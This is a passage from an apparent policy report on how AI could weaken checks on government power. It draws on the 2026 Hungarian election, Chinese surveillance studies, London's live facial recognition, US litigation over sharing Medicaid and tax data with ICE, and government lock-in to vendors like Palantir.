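Officials lower down are easier to replace with AI. Szabó knew that his superiors had blocked an investigation because he was one of the investigators. If software had sorted the evidence and closed the file, there might have been no detective to object. Henry's plan also needed a human recruit, and the recruit turned against him. If an AI system could break into the party's network unaided, there would be no recruit to take screenshots of the offer. AI seems most able to remove this one of the six, although it could also help the party's own staff detect an intruder.

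Direkt36 and Telex published the story about three weeks before the vote, and it still drew attention despite AI fakes. AI could help small newsrooms like these search contracts and company records that they don't have the staff to read. The greater danger is to their sources. Daily News Hungary reported in *Investigator goes public over alleged operation targeting Tisza Party* that police searched Szabó's home and workplace only after he had spoken publicly. By using AI to better analyze phone and location data, a government might identify such a source before the interview appeared, and other officials would then be less willing to talk.

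Volunteers face a similar risk. In November 2025, somebody leaked the personal email addresses of almost 200,000 Tisza supporters, according to Daily News Hungary's *Assassination-style secret service plot targeted Tisza Party*. The government blamed the party's carelessness, and Magyar blamed a Russian-style hacking attack. Officials reading such a long list by hand could make limited use of it, but AI could match the names to public employees, contractors and people on benefits within hours, letting the government pressure those with most to lose. Whether people stopped volunteering would depend on whether they expected punishment, and in Hungary the leak didn't prevent a Tisza landslide. AI can also do some of the writing, translation and planning that a new party can't afford, so volunteering might increase in a freer country.

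AI would probably not stop people from getting angry about corruption. They can see the state of their hospital for themselves, and Fidesz's AI videos about war and taxes did not distract enough of them from those conditions. AI could help expose corruption by tracing which companies win contracts and who owns them, or it could help officials disguise it. A government that became much richer through AI could also spend some of the money on better services, which might make voters more forgiving.

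The vote count depended little on software, because Hungarians vote on paper and people count the ballots. Orbán also did not dispute the result. If he had, he would have needed election officials, judges and police to support him against a clear majority. AI that replaced enough of them would make refusing to leave office more feasible.

A government that used AI against its opponents might only need to reduce the size of their victory. With nine fewer seats, Tisza would still have made Magyar prime minister, but it could not have changed the constitution alone. To remove Sulyok or end the Budget Council's veto, it would have needed at least one vote from Fidesz or from Our Homeland, a far-right party that won six seats.

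## Statistical studies of surveillance, protest and public acceptance

The Hungarian campaign offers little evidence on how AI surveillance affects people who organise against a government. There is more evidence from China, where police have bought facial recognition in large quantities since the 2010s. Researchers have compared places there that got new surveillance early, or in large amounts, with places that did not.

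### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (*AI-tocracy*, 2023) tested whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether the technology then prevents unrest. They collected 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a global news database. They matched these by place and date with government purchasing records from 2013 to 2019, which include about 28,000 contracts between security agencies and facial recognition companies. One contract, in Heilongjiang province, called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

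Police bought more software in the quarter after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations. But the unrest may not have caused the purchases, since a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for software.

To rule that out, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which police budgets don't affect. On a day when unrest breaks out somewhere in China, conditions such as thunder or rain affect whether it also breaks out in a given prefecture. The researchers used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted unrest, then used only the unrest that the weather predicted. This method gave a larger effect on purchases, between 0.35 and 0.38. That figure is somewhat fragile, because it depends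 on how the procedure randomly splits the data. Across 100 different splits, the median was 0.24, close to the result of the simple comparison.

Showing that the software works is harder, because police buy most of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how different prefectures reacted to weather that favours unrest. Where police had an average stock of facial recognition, a one-standard-deviation rise in such weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, unrest rose by only 0.69, about a quarter less. High-resolution cameras alone did not reduce the weather's effect, but cameras and facial recognition together reduced it by more than half. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and public banks made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect competent or modern local government.

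These results still call for caution because the stock of software, unlike the weather, was within people's control, and police may have done other things in the same places that discouraged protest. In average weather, extra facial recognition made almost no difference, and a larger combined stock of software and cameras went with somewhat more unrest. The typical prefecture had 2.4 episodes of unrest a quarter, with a standard deviation of about 18, so a few turbulent places heavily influence the results. The data also can't show whether people stayed at home out of fear or because police had already stopped the organisers. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's political stability depends mainly on AI yet.

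Police forces also hired fewer people in the year after buying the software, and gave a larger share of the new jobs to desk staff instead of patrol officers. This is early evidence that AI can reduce the number of people a government needs on the street, and so the number who could refuse an order.

The contracts also helped the companies. Within two years of its first police contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. Some were for commercial customers such as shops, perhaps because police data helped the company train better systems. Its chance of starting to export tripled, and companies without contracts did not seem to do worse. The estimate for commercial products is less certain than the total because the program that sorted products by customer was right only about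 72 percent of the time.

If these findings are correct, each protest leaves the government better equipped to prevent the next one, and its purchases help pay for better equipment. No single contract would look like a turning point. A slow takeoff would give a government more time to repeat this cycle.

### Arrests and public spending

A government that can identify its opponents may also treat everyone else differently. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt*, argues that dictators usually don't know who their determined opponents are, because people hide their views. Dictators therefore spend money on welfare and public services for everyone, to give moderate critics less reason to join a protest. Once surveillance reveals the determined opponents, arresting them is cheaper.

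Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system. Its first phase connected population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop them. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005 and about 280 had not, so Xu could compare how spending changed in the two groups. The second phase added street cameras, starting with pilot counties in three waves between 2008 and 2012.

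In the counties that finished the first phase early, spending on police, prosecutors and courts grew 3.6 to 11.6 percent more than elsewhere, depending on the method. Welfare spending still rose, but by about 31 million yuan less per county than it would have otherwise, and agricultural spending rose by about 10 million yuan less. Education spending showed no clear change. The extra police spending was too small to explain these shortfalls, which supports Xu's view that local governments had less need to buy goodwill.

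In the second phase, the number of political prisoners almost doubled in the pilot counties compared with the others. The average county had only 0.13 new political prisoners a year, and the counts come from human rights groups' lists, which are certainly incomplete. Xu also finds that pilot counties had fewer hospital beds and smaller harvests than expected. The harvest figures are weak evidence about government spending, because many other things affect harvests.

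Xu's study offers some support for Kulveit and colleagues' claim that governments treat people well partly because they need them. Chinese county governments still needed workers and taxpayers, but they seem to have needed general goodwill a little less, and they spent less on it. This happened even though their databases and cameras were primitive by present standards.

### Whether people get used to surveillance

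By 2017, pilot counties and other counties again had about the same number of political prisoners. Xu suggests that police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents may have learned to hide, but he can't tell which from his data. The second explanation would mean that surveillance becomes somewhat less effective over time, whereas the first would mean that it had already worked.

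Both Chinese studies rely on data from 2020 or earlier, before AI could cheaply read and summarise millions of private messages. Later research has looked more at ordinary citizens. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance* that constant monitoring in China makes people more obedient in everyday matters, because they regulate their own behaviour and watch one another. Chen and Zhan expect this effect to weaken as people get used to being watched and reconsider how likely punishment is.

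Xu has also compared digital surveillance with the older use of human informers. According to a summary of his talk in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), in experiments both deterred people from taking part in politics, and a national survey and a natural experiment based on the 2015 Tianjin explosion supported this. But digital surveillance, which doesn't need a neighbour or colleague to inform on anyone, feels less intrusive, so Xu expects it to spread quickly without much resistance.

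People who get used to surveillance may object to it less, but it may also do less to deter them from breaking rules. That would help someone who wants to ignore a parking rule more than someone who wants to organise a strike, because the organiser still has good reason to expect arrest. A government could therefore lose some everyday obedience while keeping its power over the people most able to oppose it.

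None of these studies shows that people approve of surveillance more once it is in place. To test that directly, researchers would have to interview the same people before cameras were installed and again a few years later. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), researchers asked a representative sample of 3,920 adults in England and Wales about police facial recognition. A single survey can't show whether familiarity changed anyone's mind, and people who support using facial recognition to find a rapist may not support using it to identify everyone at a march.

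### The growth of live facial recognition in London

Britain is a useful case because its police publish figures. Live facial recognition scans the faces of people walking past a camera and compares them with a watchlist. The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, first tested it at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and has used it operationally since 2020, according to the South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. The newspaper counted more than 3.5 million faces scanned and 1,010 arrests in 2025.

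According to the Metropolitan Police's annual report, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), live facial recognition led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, and more than a quarter of the arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the cameras scanned more than three million faces that year and raised ten false alerts. Eight of the ten concerned black people, though the Met considers the sample too small to show bias.

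Results vary a good deal from place to place. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that police in Westminster used facial recognition cameras 34 times in 2025. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) describes a six-month trial in Croydon, south London, where the Met attached cameras to lampposts instead of vans. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports on a separate £320,000 trial by the railway police.

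| Place and period | Faces scanned | Arrests | Arrests per 10,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 962 | About 3 |
| London, 2025 | Over 3.5 million | 1,010 | About 3 |
| Westminster, 2025 | Over 1 million | 147 | About 1.5 |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | 173 | About 3.7 |
| London railways, trial reported in 2026 | Over 500,000 | None directly | 0 |

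The first two rows overlap, and the Westminster figures are part of the London total for 2025. The system deletes the data of anyone who does not match, so a commuter who passes the same camera every day probably counts many times.

The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5 percent during the trial. But that figure compares Croydon with the previous year, so it can't show how much of the fall the cameras caused.

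Each extension has been fairly small. The Met moved its live facial recognition cameras from vans to lampposts in Croydon, and then planned permanent cameras on Oxford Street from December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). In November 2026, a hundred officers began testing handheld facial recognition. Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group, criticised this as an intrusive scan without consent. A year earlier, the group had warned that the cameras could make London "feel like an open prison".

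Police have also widened the purposes for which they use facial recognition. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, they used it to stop 86 registered sex offenders, and arrested seven for breaking the conditions imposed on them. Many people would support this, but it goes beyond finding suspects who are on the run. Critics call such expansion function creep, the use of data or a tool beyond the purpose that justified it. The police have come to treat facial recognition as ordinary equipment, whether or not Londoners have become more favourable to it.

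### How courts and ministers have responded

In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition in the Bridges case, because the force had no clear criteria for whom it could put on a watchlist or where it could use the cameras. The Met's current policy, from September 2024, is more specific. It allows live facial recognition at crime hotspots, major events, important sites, places where missing people may be, and places where intelligence suggests a particular person will appear. Before each deployment, officers must consider its effect on people's rights, including the risk of discouraging lawful protest.

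Shaun Thompson, a community volunteer, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged this policy in court. The system had mistaken Thompson for his brother, and officers had questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give his fingerprints. Carlo argued that facial recognition at demonstrations discourages people from attending. The judges rejected the claim in April 2026. According to the High Court of Justice's press summary, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), they found the policy clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. They accepted that the technology could affect the right to protest, but considered the required assessment a real safeguard. They gave no weight to much of Carlo's evidence, which they regarded as opinion, so the case did little to establish how many people the cameras keep away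 from demonstrations.

The ruling did not decide whether London has too much facial recognition, because Thompson and Carlo had not argued that the policy was disproportionate. The judges excluded expert reports on how much of London the policy covered and how well the technology worked, because these did not bear on the legal question. They also rejected the argument that the technology had become materially more intrusive since the Bridges case. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) thinks this narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. A court that only considers whether the rules are clear could approve every extension without considering the total, much like the citizens who compare each small step with the one before. The claimants planned to appeal, according to *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*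 (Starkey, 2026).

Parliament can consider the total, and the government now wants it to pass a law specifically on police use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published that November, calls the existing rules a "vast patchwork system". The government promises independent testing for bias, a legal code of practice, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. Police would be able to use facial recognition only when they believe that wanted people could be in the area, a condition that most busy streets in London might meet. The government has also paid to triple the number of camera vans.

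William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan, but in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he says it leaves open who will decide which uses are acceptable, how police will judge whether a use is necessary, and whether the watchdog will have enough resources. The bill had not yet reached Parliament when he wrote.

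The slow growth of facial recognition in Britain gave people time to respond. Campaigners sued, a court demanded clearer rules, and ministers proposed a law. But the law will come at least ten years after the first test, and the responses so far have regulated the technology's spread without doing much to limit it.

### What the Chinese findings mean for democracies

The software can identify people in a crowd in London as well as in Heilongjiang, and elected governments also use it after unrest. In October 2026, Crow's Nest reported that French police were using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters. Rioting is a crime, but police could use the same search to find people who only marched. Companies that develop products for the Chinese police can sell them abroad. Any police force that automates patrols needs fewer officers.

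Xu's findings about public spending are less likely to apply in democracies. Voters who lose a hospital can remove the government responsible, whether or not it knows who its opponents are. Xu also points out that democratic leaders already learn what people think from elections, the press and open debate, so they learn less from surveillance. Public exposure can also force governments to cut back surveillance. After Edward Snowden revealed secret US surveillance in 2013, Congress restricted the collection of phone records, although the US government has more recently been linking databases that it once kept apart.

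These protections are weakest in a country whose elected leader is already removing checks. Xu describes how Venezuela's government treated the several million people who signed petitions for the 2004 recall vote against Hugo Chávez. It put their names into a simple program and distributed it to officials. The people it identified later earned about 5 percent less, and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points. Venezuela still held elections, and the government needed only a searchable list to make opposition costly. Facial recognition could produce a similar list of people who attended a demonstration, even if they had signed nothing.

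In London, the rules on watchlists and deletion prevent this. The Met wrote them as part of its own policy and can revise them, subject to the courts. A government that persuaded it to loosen them would not need to install any new cameras. An act of Parliament would be harder to change quietly, but Webster's first question about the new law was how much of the oversight it would contain and how much ministers would leave to the code of practice.

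## Court and government records of data linking in the United States

British ministers are still preparing a law on police facial recognition, but a US statute has since 1974 limited what federal agencies can do with personal records. Federal officials have nevertheless, since January 2025, linked many records that earlier administrations kept separate. Opponents sued, and the lawsuits forced the government to explain in writing what it had shared, with whom and why. Few cases of function creep are as well documented, but the court files contain accusations as well as judges' findings and government admissions.

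### How the Privacy Act keeps files apart

In the 1960s, President Lyndon Johnson's administration proposed a national data bank that would pool records held by separate agencies. Planners wanted better statistics, but critics feared that the government would keep a file on every citizen, and Congress never approved the proposal. EPIC, a privacy group that has sued over several recent data-sharing programmes, traces the Privacy Act of 1974 to that proposal. The Watergate scandal gave Congress a further reason to act, because President Richard Nixon had used tax data and personnel records against his opponents.

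Under the Act, an agency can't disclose a record that it looks up by a person's name or identifying number unless that person consents in writing or one of twelve exceptions applies. Brookings' *Privacy under siege* (2025) identifies two exceptions that give agencies broad discretion. Officials may see their own agency's records if they have a "need" for them in their work, but the Act does not define "need". Agencies may also send records elsewhere for a "routine use", meaning a use compatible with the reason they collected them. Each agency writes its own list of routine uses, and courts have accepted uses that help an agency fulfil its mission.

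A government could therefore build the kind of central database that Congress refused in the 1960s without obviously breaking the Act. One agency would announce a new set of records for catching fraud. Every other agency would publish a notice listing the transfer of data to that agency as a routine use, and invite comments. Opponents could object that catching fraud has little to do with why a veterans' hospital keeps therapy notes. But Brookings doubts that the Act, as written, would stop a government that followed all the procedures.

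The Act's remedies are weak too. People whose records an agency misuses can sue for damages, but they must prove the agency acted intentionally or wilfully, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that they can't recover damages for emotional distress. Courts can rarely use the Act to order an agency to stop sharing data, so opponents often sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to give adequate reasons for their decisions. The Privacy Act also protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents, so it doesn't cover someone on a student visa.

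Congress has sometimes intervened. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Defense Department's research agency began work on Total Information Awareness, a system for searching financial, medical, travel and other records for signs of a planned attack. Congress ended the program's funding in 2003 in response to public anger, although some of the research moved to a group working with the National Security Agency. Less conspicuous projects survived. In *Ordinary Origins*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2026) argues that data-sharing systems built for security after 2001 quietly became the basis of automated immigration enforcement.

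### The 2025 order and DOGE's access

On the day he returned to office in January 2025, President Donald Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team led at first by Elon Musk, to look for waste and fraud. Its staff sought access to the Treasury's payment system, federal employees' personnel files and Social Security Administration databases, among others. On 20 March, Trump signed an executive order against "information silos". He told agencies to share and consolidate their unclassified records, and to obtain "unfettered access" to data from any state programme that receives federal money. The stated aims were to cut duplication and to detect fraud and overpayments. An executive order can direct how agencies work but can't override a statute, as Venzke (2025) points out in *Data Silos, Dossiers, and Surveillance*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union.

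The government has a reasonable case for linking some files, because agencies sometimes pay people who aren't entitled to the money and comparing records can reveal this. Venzke agrees that links can help, but prefers temporary ones made for a particular project. DOGE's early results did little to justify access to everything. Its staff reportedly found 120-year-olds drawing Social Security, which Venzke attributes to a misreading of the way old software handles missing dates. According to Brookings, new anti-fraud checks on telephone benefit claims flagged two out of 110,000 as very likely to be fraudulent and slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25 percent.

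By June 2025, opponents had filed at least twelve lawsuits alleging that disclosures to DOGE broke the Privacy Act. A federal judge in Maryland blocked DOGE's access to Social Security records because the government had not explained why it needed all of them, and she compared the government's approach to "hitting a fly with a sledgehammer". Less than three months later, the Supreme Court allowed DOGE to access the records while the case continued. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted in her dissent that fraud reviews normally start with anonymised data.

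A whistleblower alleged to a Democratic congressman that DOGE staff carried backpacks full of laptops, each with access to a different agency's systems, and used them to combine databases. A White House spokesman confirmed to *The Atlantic* that DOGE was combining data from several agencies but didn't say which data.

In May 2025, EPIC and others also sued over the Department of Agriculture's demand for states' personal data on millions of people who receive food assistance, and the department temporarily backed down. EPIC has also joined a lawsuit over the government's expansion of SAVE, a federal system for checking immigration status. EPIC alleges that naturalised citizens have been removed from the voter rolls as a result. If so, linked data has already weakened a formal check on power, because some of those citizens may be unable to vote against the people who linked it.

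### Tax records

Tax law is stricter than the Privacy Act. Officials can disclose tax returns only in narrowly defined cases, and those who break this rule may face criminal penalties. Many immigrants without legal status file returns on the understanding that the information will stay with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In April 2025, the government agreed to let Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, ask the IRS for the addresses of people ICE was looking for. The government relied on an exception for criminal investigations.

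Immigrant groups sued, but in May a judge refused to block the agreement because its terms fell within the exception. In November, another judge found that the IRS had probably broken the law when it sent ICE about 47,000 addresses, and blocked further sharing. According to a later Fox News headline, a second federal judge also blocked the sharing. The first challenge failed because the judge had little to examine except the agreement's wording. ICE already had the addresses by the time a judge could examine the sharing itself.

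### From a health insurance form to ICE

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, keeps records on more than 78 million people. Immigrants without legal status can't enrol in the full programme, but it pays for some of their emergency care, so its files contain many of their addresses. The Economic Policy Institute notes that officials had explicitly told enrollees that the government would not use their information for immigration enforcement. ICE had followed a policy to that effect since at least 2013. Since 2025, the government has used addresses from Medicaid forms for several new purposes.

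| When | What happened to the address | Purpose | How well established |
|---|---|---|---|
| On enrolment | A state agency recorded it and sent it to a federal database | Running health insurance | Undisputed |
| June 2025 | Federal health officials began sharing it with ICE | Finding people to deport | Court finding |
| January 2026 | ICE received files that included citizens and lawful residents | The same | Government admission |
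| By July 2026 | ICE had passed data from January to Palantir, a data analytics company | Integrating and analysing data | Court filings; Palantir says the data has been purged |
| Unknown | An officer sees it in ELITE, an app that Palantir built for ICE | Choosing whom to look for, and where | ELITE displays addresses, but nobody has shown that the January files reached it |

Twenty states sued in July 2025, and two more joined later. They allege that health officials first handed over the data in secret and signed a formal agreement with ICE only after colleagues objected, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that ICE appeared to have access to all information about all Medicaid patients, including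 citizens. He saw nothing inherently unlawful in using health agencies' data for immigration enforcement. But he found that the agencies had dropped a long-standing policy without properly considering the consequences, so he barred them from using the states' data this way until they did.

The agencies wrote down their reasons, and in December Chhabria let much of the sharing go ahead. Under federal law, any agency's information about the identity and location of foreigners in the country "shall be made available" on request to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE. "Congress could not have made a clearer statement", Chhabria wrote in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Foreigners usually have to give DHS these details anyway. Chhabria called the agencies' documents "hardly masterpieces" but accepted their reasoning,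 including their view that immigrants' reliance on the old promise deserved little or no weight.

Chhabria still limited the data ICE could receive from the 22 states to the citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number of people living in the country unlawfully. If officials could not separate those people from citizens and lawful residents, they could not share the data at all. The government had failed to explain why it might need more data. Its lawyers said at a hearing that the policy covered only people who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, but they later wrote that it did not rule out obtaining data about citizens.

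Requiring a government to give reasons for its decisions does little to restrain it if it is willing to provide them. Chhabria's first ruling delayed the sharing by less than five months. After that, ICE could lawfully get current addresses, which seem to be most of what it wanted.

### What the government admitted in 2026

The first injunction expired on 5 January 2026. Two days later, health officials sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally. Another file, about refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens.

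For more than two months, the states asked the government whether it was obeying the new order, and they quote its replies in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026). On 6 February, government lawyers wrote that holding a green card or visa did not completely settle whether someone was in the country legally. Two weeks later, they wrote that ICE had not loaded the data into any system its officers used and had not used it in any operation. In late March, as the states prepared to go back to court, the government said that ICE would delete the data it had received.

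At a hearing on 30 April, the government agreed to temporarily stop using the 22 states' Medicaid data, as Adlin (2026) reported in *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*. Judge Chhabria warned its lawyers that the government couldn't use the information unless it was careful enough with it. In late May, after officials had admitted what the January files contained, he ordered a temporary halt to the data sharing.

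MPR News' *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports more admissions in July. Health officials had mistakenly sent ICE the file on millions of people a second time while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE staff deleted it, then searched more widely and found that half a dozen users still had the January copy. An ICE section chief told the court that nobody had used the second file for law enforcement. He also said it was technically difficult to promise that ICE had found every version.

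The states then made public that ICE had passed the improperly shared data to Palantir. Palantir says that its customers control their own data and that the file was deleted on the government's instructions. When the states asked how officials had confirmed the deletion, the officials replied that the data had gone through a Microsoft Teams chat and was no longer there. A redacted transcript appears to show ICE staff asking Palantir to delete the file.

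The government has admitted that it shared data it was not allowed to share more than once. It calls the second transfer inadvertent, while the states accuse it of choosing to disregard parts of the order. Nothing in these filings shows that ICE used the January files to arrest anyone. But the case is good evidence that courts can't easily undo a transfer of data, because no one can see whether every copy has been deleted.

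On 3 September, Chhabria ruled that ICE cannot have the Medicaid data of immigrants with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. The government had asked for data on a much broader group, potentially everyone without some form of permanent status. Chhabria was also sceptical about giving ICE data on people with temporary protection from deportation, including those who arrived as children, and told the two sides to agree on how to protect people in the country lawfully. His order does not cover data from the other 28 states.

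That same month, a federal judge in New York refused to block a plan to share aid recipients' information with DHS and other agencies. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that the nonprofit groups challenging the plan had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm. The lawsuits have therefore limited the flow of data to ICE but have not stopped it.

### The ELITE app

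ICE officers had an app called ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting) on their phones during a large immigration operation in Minneapolis in the winter of 2025–26. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) describes how the app combines data from government agencies and other sources to produce a file on each person, put people into lists and map their locations. It also gives a confidence score for how accurate the information is likely to be.

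ICE has broad authority to collect information to find people it may lawfully deport, but the E-Government Act of 2002 requires agencies to assess the privacy risks of a system that handles personal information before they deploy it. DHS never published the required assessment for ELITE. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former senior DHS official, told Loftus that the app had not gone through the usual process for preventing abuse. An assessment would have described what information the app collects and how officials share it, which might have settled whether Medicaid addresses end up on officers' phones.

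ICE added more than 12,000 employees in a rapid hiring drive around the time ELITE came into use. Five ICE officials in different regions told Loftus that the app comes standard on every deportation officer's phone, and that officers with incomplete background checks were still working. One recent recruit said that officers could open the app without full clearance. No court has tested these statements to a journalist, and neither DHS nor Palantir responded to Loftus's questions.

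Outsiders have little power to force DHS to publish an assessment. In a separate case in 2017, a federal appeals court ruled that EPIC had no standing to sue over a missing assessment. ELITE was still in use in September 2026.

### Whether automated enforcement escapes accountability

In October 2026, Sharma argued in *The Immigration Enforcement Hydra Without a Kill Switch*, an article on the legal website Lawfare, that automated immigration enforcement sidesteps institutional accountability and that nobody can switch it off. She opens with a bill that would let the secretary of homeland security, who oversees ICE and its automated enforcement, shut down some private companies' AI models in an emergency.

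In Tech Policy Press' *Why Palantir's ImmigrationOS Endangers Democracy and the Rule of Law*, Sharma and her co-authors also argue that technology suppliers now act as a third governing power in immigration, between the federal government and the states, and that these companies turn policy into code. If a company's programmers decide how much weight an old address gets in a confidence score, they affect whose door an officer knocks on, although no legislature has voted on the formula. ICE pays Palantir to run such software, so switching it off would mean finding a replacement.

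Another Lawfare article gives an example of how such code can go wrong. An algorithm that rated the risk posed by people under supervision took into account how closely officials were already monitoring them. Closer supervision therefore made a high-risk rating more likely, which could justify even closer supervision. The article argues that when agencies disclose only a small fraction of their AI tools, outsiders tend to discover such errors after officials already rely on the system.

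The court records support part of Sharma's argument. ICE couldn't guarantee that it had found every copy of a single file, and the public has no official account of what ELITE does with people's data. But the failures in the Medicaid case were mostly human, since someone sent the wrong file and others kept copies of it. A well-designed automated system might have blocked the transfer or recorded who opened the file. The states also used the courts to obtain admissions that the government had not volunteered, so there was some accountability for its data sharing. Automation matters more once an officer has an address on their phone, because the officer can act on it the same day, whereas the states needed months to find out what ICE had received.

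### The checks that acted

State governments were the most effective check in the Medicaid case. They had supplied the data, employed lawyers who could follow the case for more than a year, and could show that they themselves would be harmed. An individual patient would probably never have learned about the January files. Much of what the public knows about ELITE came from journalists and from whistleblowers inside ICE.

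Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, might normally have found some of these problems first. In January 2025, Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them, including the one at the health department. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

In November 2026, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to hold hearings on AI and issue subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Committees could use them to find out what data ELITE contains and who else received the Medicaid files. Congress could also refuse to fund a programme, as it did with Total Information Awareness, but in 2025 it gave ICE about $75 billion to spend over several years. To strengthen the Privacy Act before the next presidential election, Democrats would need either Trump's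 signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

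## Contract records of government dependence on single AI vendors

ICE depends on Palantir to run the software that holds its case files, and would still do so if Congress cut its budget or strengthened the Privacy Act. This is an example of vendor lock-in, where a customer stays with one supplier because leaving would be too expensive, slow or disruptive. Lock-in weakens a material check, because a customer's main leverage over a supplier is the threat to switch to another.

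### How switching costs build up

A buyer stays with its current supplier as long as switching to a rival would cost more than it saves. Suppose a ministry is about to sign a new five-year contract. A rival would charge £50 million, and switching would cost another £5 million. The current supplier can then charge almost £55 million and keep the contract, even if its software is no better.

The cost of moving tends to grow as the ministry uses the software. In this invented example, it rises sixfold in four years:

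| Cost of moving | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Converting stored data | £2m | £6m |
| Retraining staff | £1m | £5m |
| Reconnecting linked systems | £1m | £12m |
| Running old and new software side by side | £1m | £7m |
| Total | £5m | £30m |
| Most the supplier can charge for the next five years | £55m | £80m |

The number of links between systems can grow faster than the number of systems. If every system exchanges data with every other, three systems need three connections, but ten need 45.

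A supplier that expects to overcharge later has a reason to sell cheaply at first. The economists Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern "bargains-then-ripoffs" in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007). A buyer can protect itself by negotiating future prices and exit terms before it signs, while it can still choose another supplier.

In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the US federal government, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic also offered its Claude models for $1, and Google charged 47 cents per agency. An agency can easily replace a chatbot that officials use only to draft letters, but replacing it becomes much harder once the agency has built its own tools on it and linked it to its records. The prices of later contracts therefore matter more than the introductory price. The low prices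 don't prove that the companies planned to overcharge later, since they were also competing with one another for customers and prestige.

### The US Army's agreement with Palantir

In July 2025, the US Army merged 75 contracts and subcontracts for Palantir's software into one agreement. It lasts up to ten years and lets the Army and other parts of the Defense Department buy up to $10 billion of software. The U.S. Army (2025) describes that figure as a maximum, not a commitment. Palantir gives larger discounts as purchases grow, and the Army no longer pays resellers' fees.

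According to Breaking Defense's *Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal* (2025), Army contracting official Danielle Moyer said the Army has to buy a minimum amount, which she did not disclose. After that, she said, the Army can leave "without any repercussions" if a competitor offers something better. These terms don't determine what it would cost to retrain soldiers or rebuild links between systems. The discounts also make it harder to leave gradually, because a rival with a better product for one task has to beat a price that already reflects everything else the Army buys from Palantir.

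The Army has a good argument for buying this way. It was already paying for Palantir's software through dozens of separate deals, and *Smarter Acquisition* (U.S. Army) estimates that the Army's first enterprise contracts, including Palantir's, could save up to $5.3 billion. However, *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) notes that the agreement came four months after the Army abruptly cancelled plans for a different $10 billion software contract.

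The agreement has not yet come up for renewal, but the Pentagon has kept expanding its use of Palantir. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, reports that an August 2026 memo orders agencies to find uses for the company's software, whereas agencies normally identify a need before looking for a supplier. According to Wakeman, the memo also lacks the justifications that the rules require for no-bid work.

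### How ICE moved more of its work to Palantir

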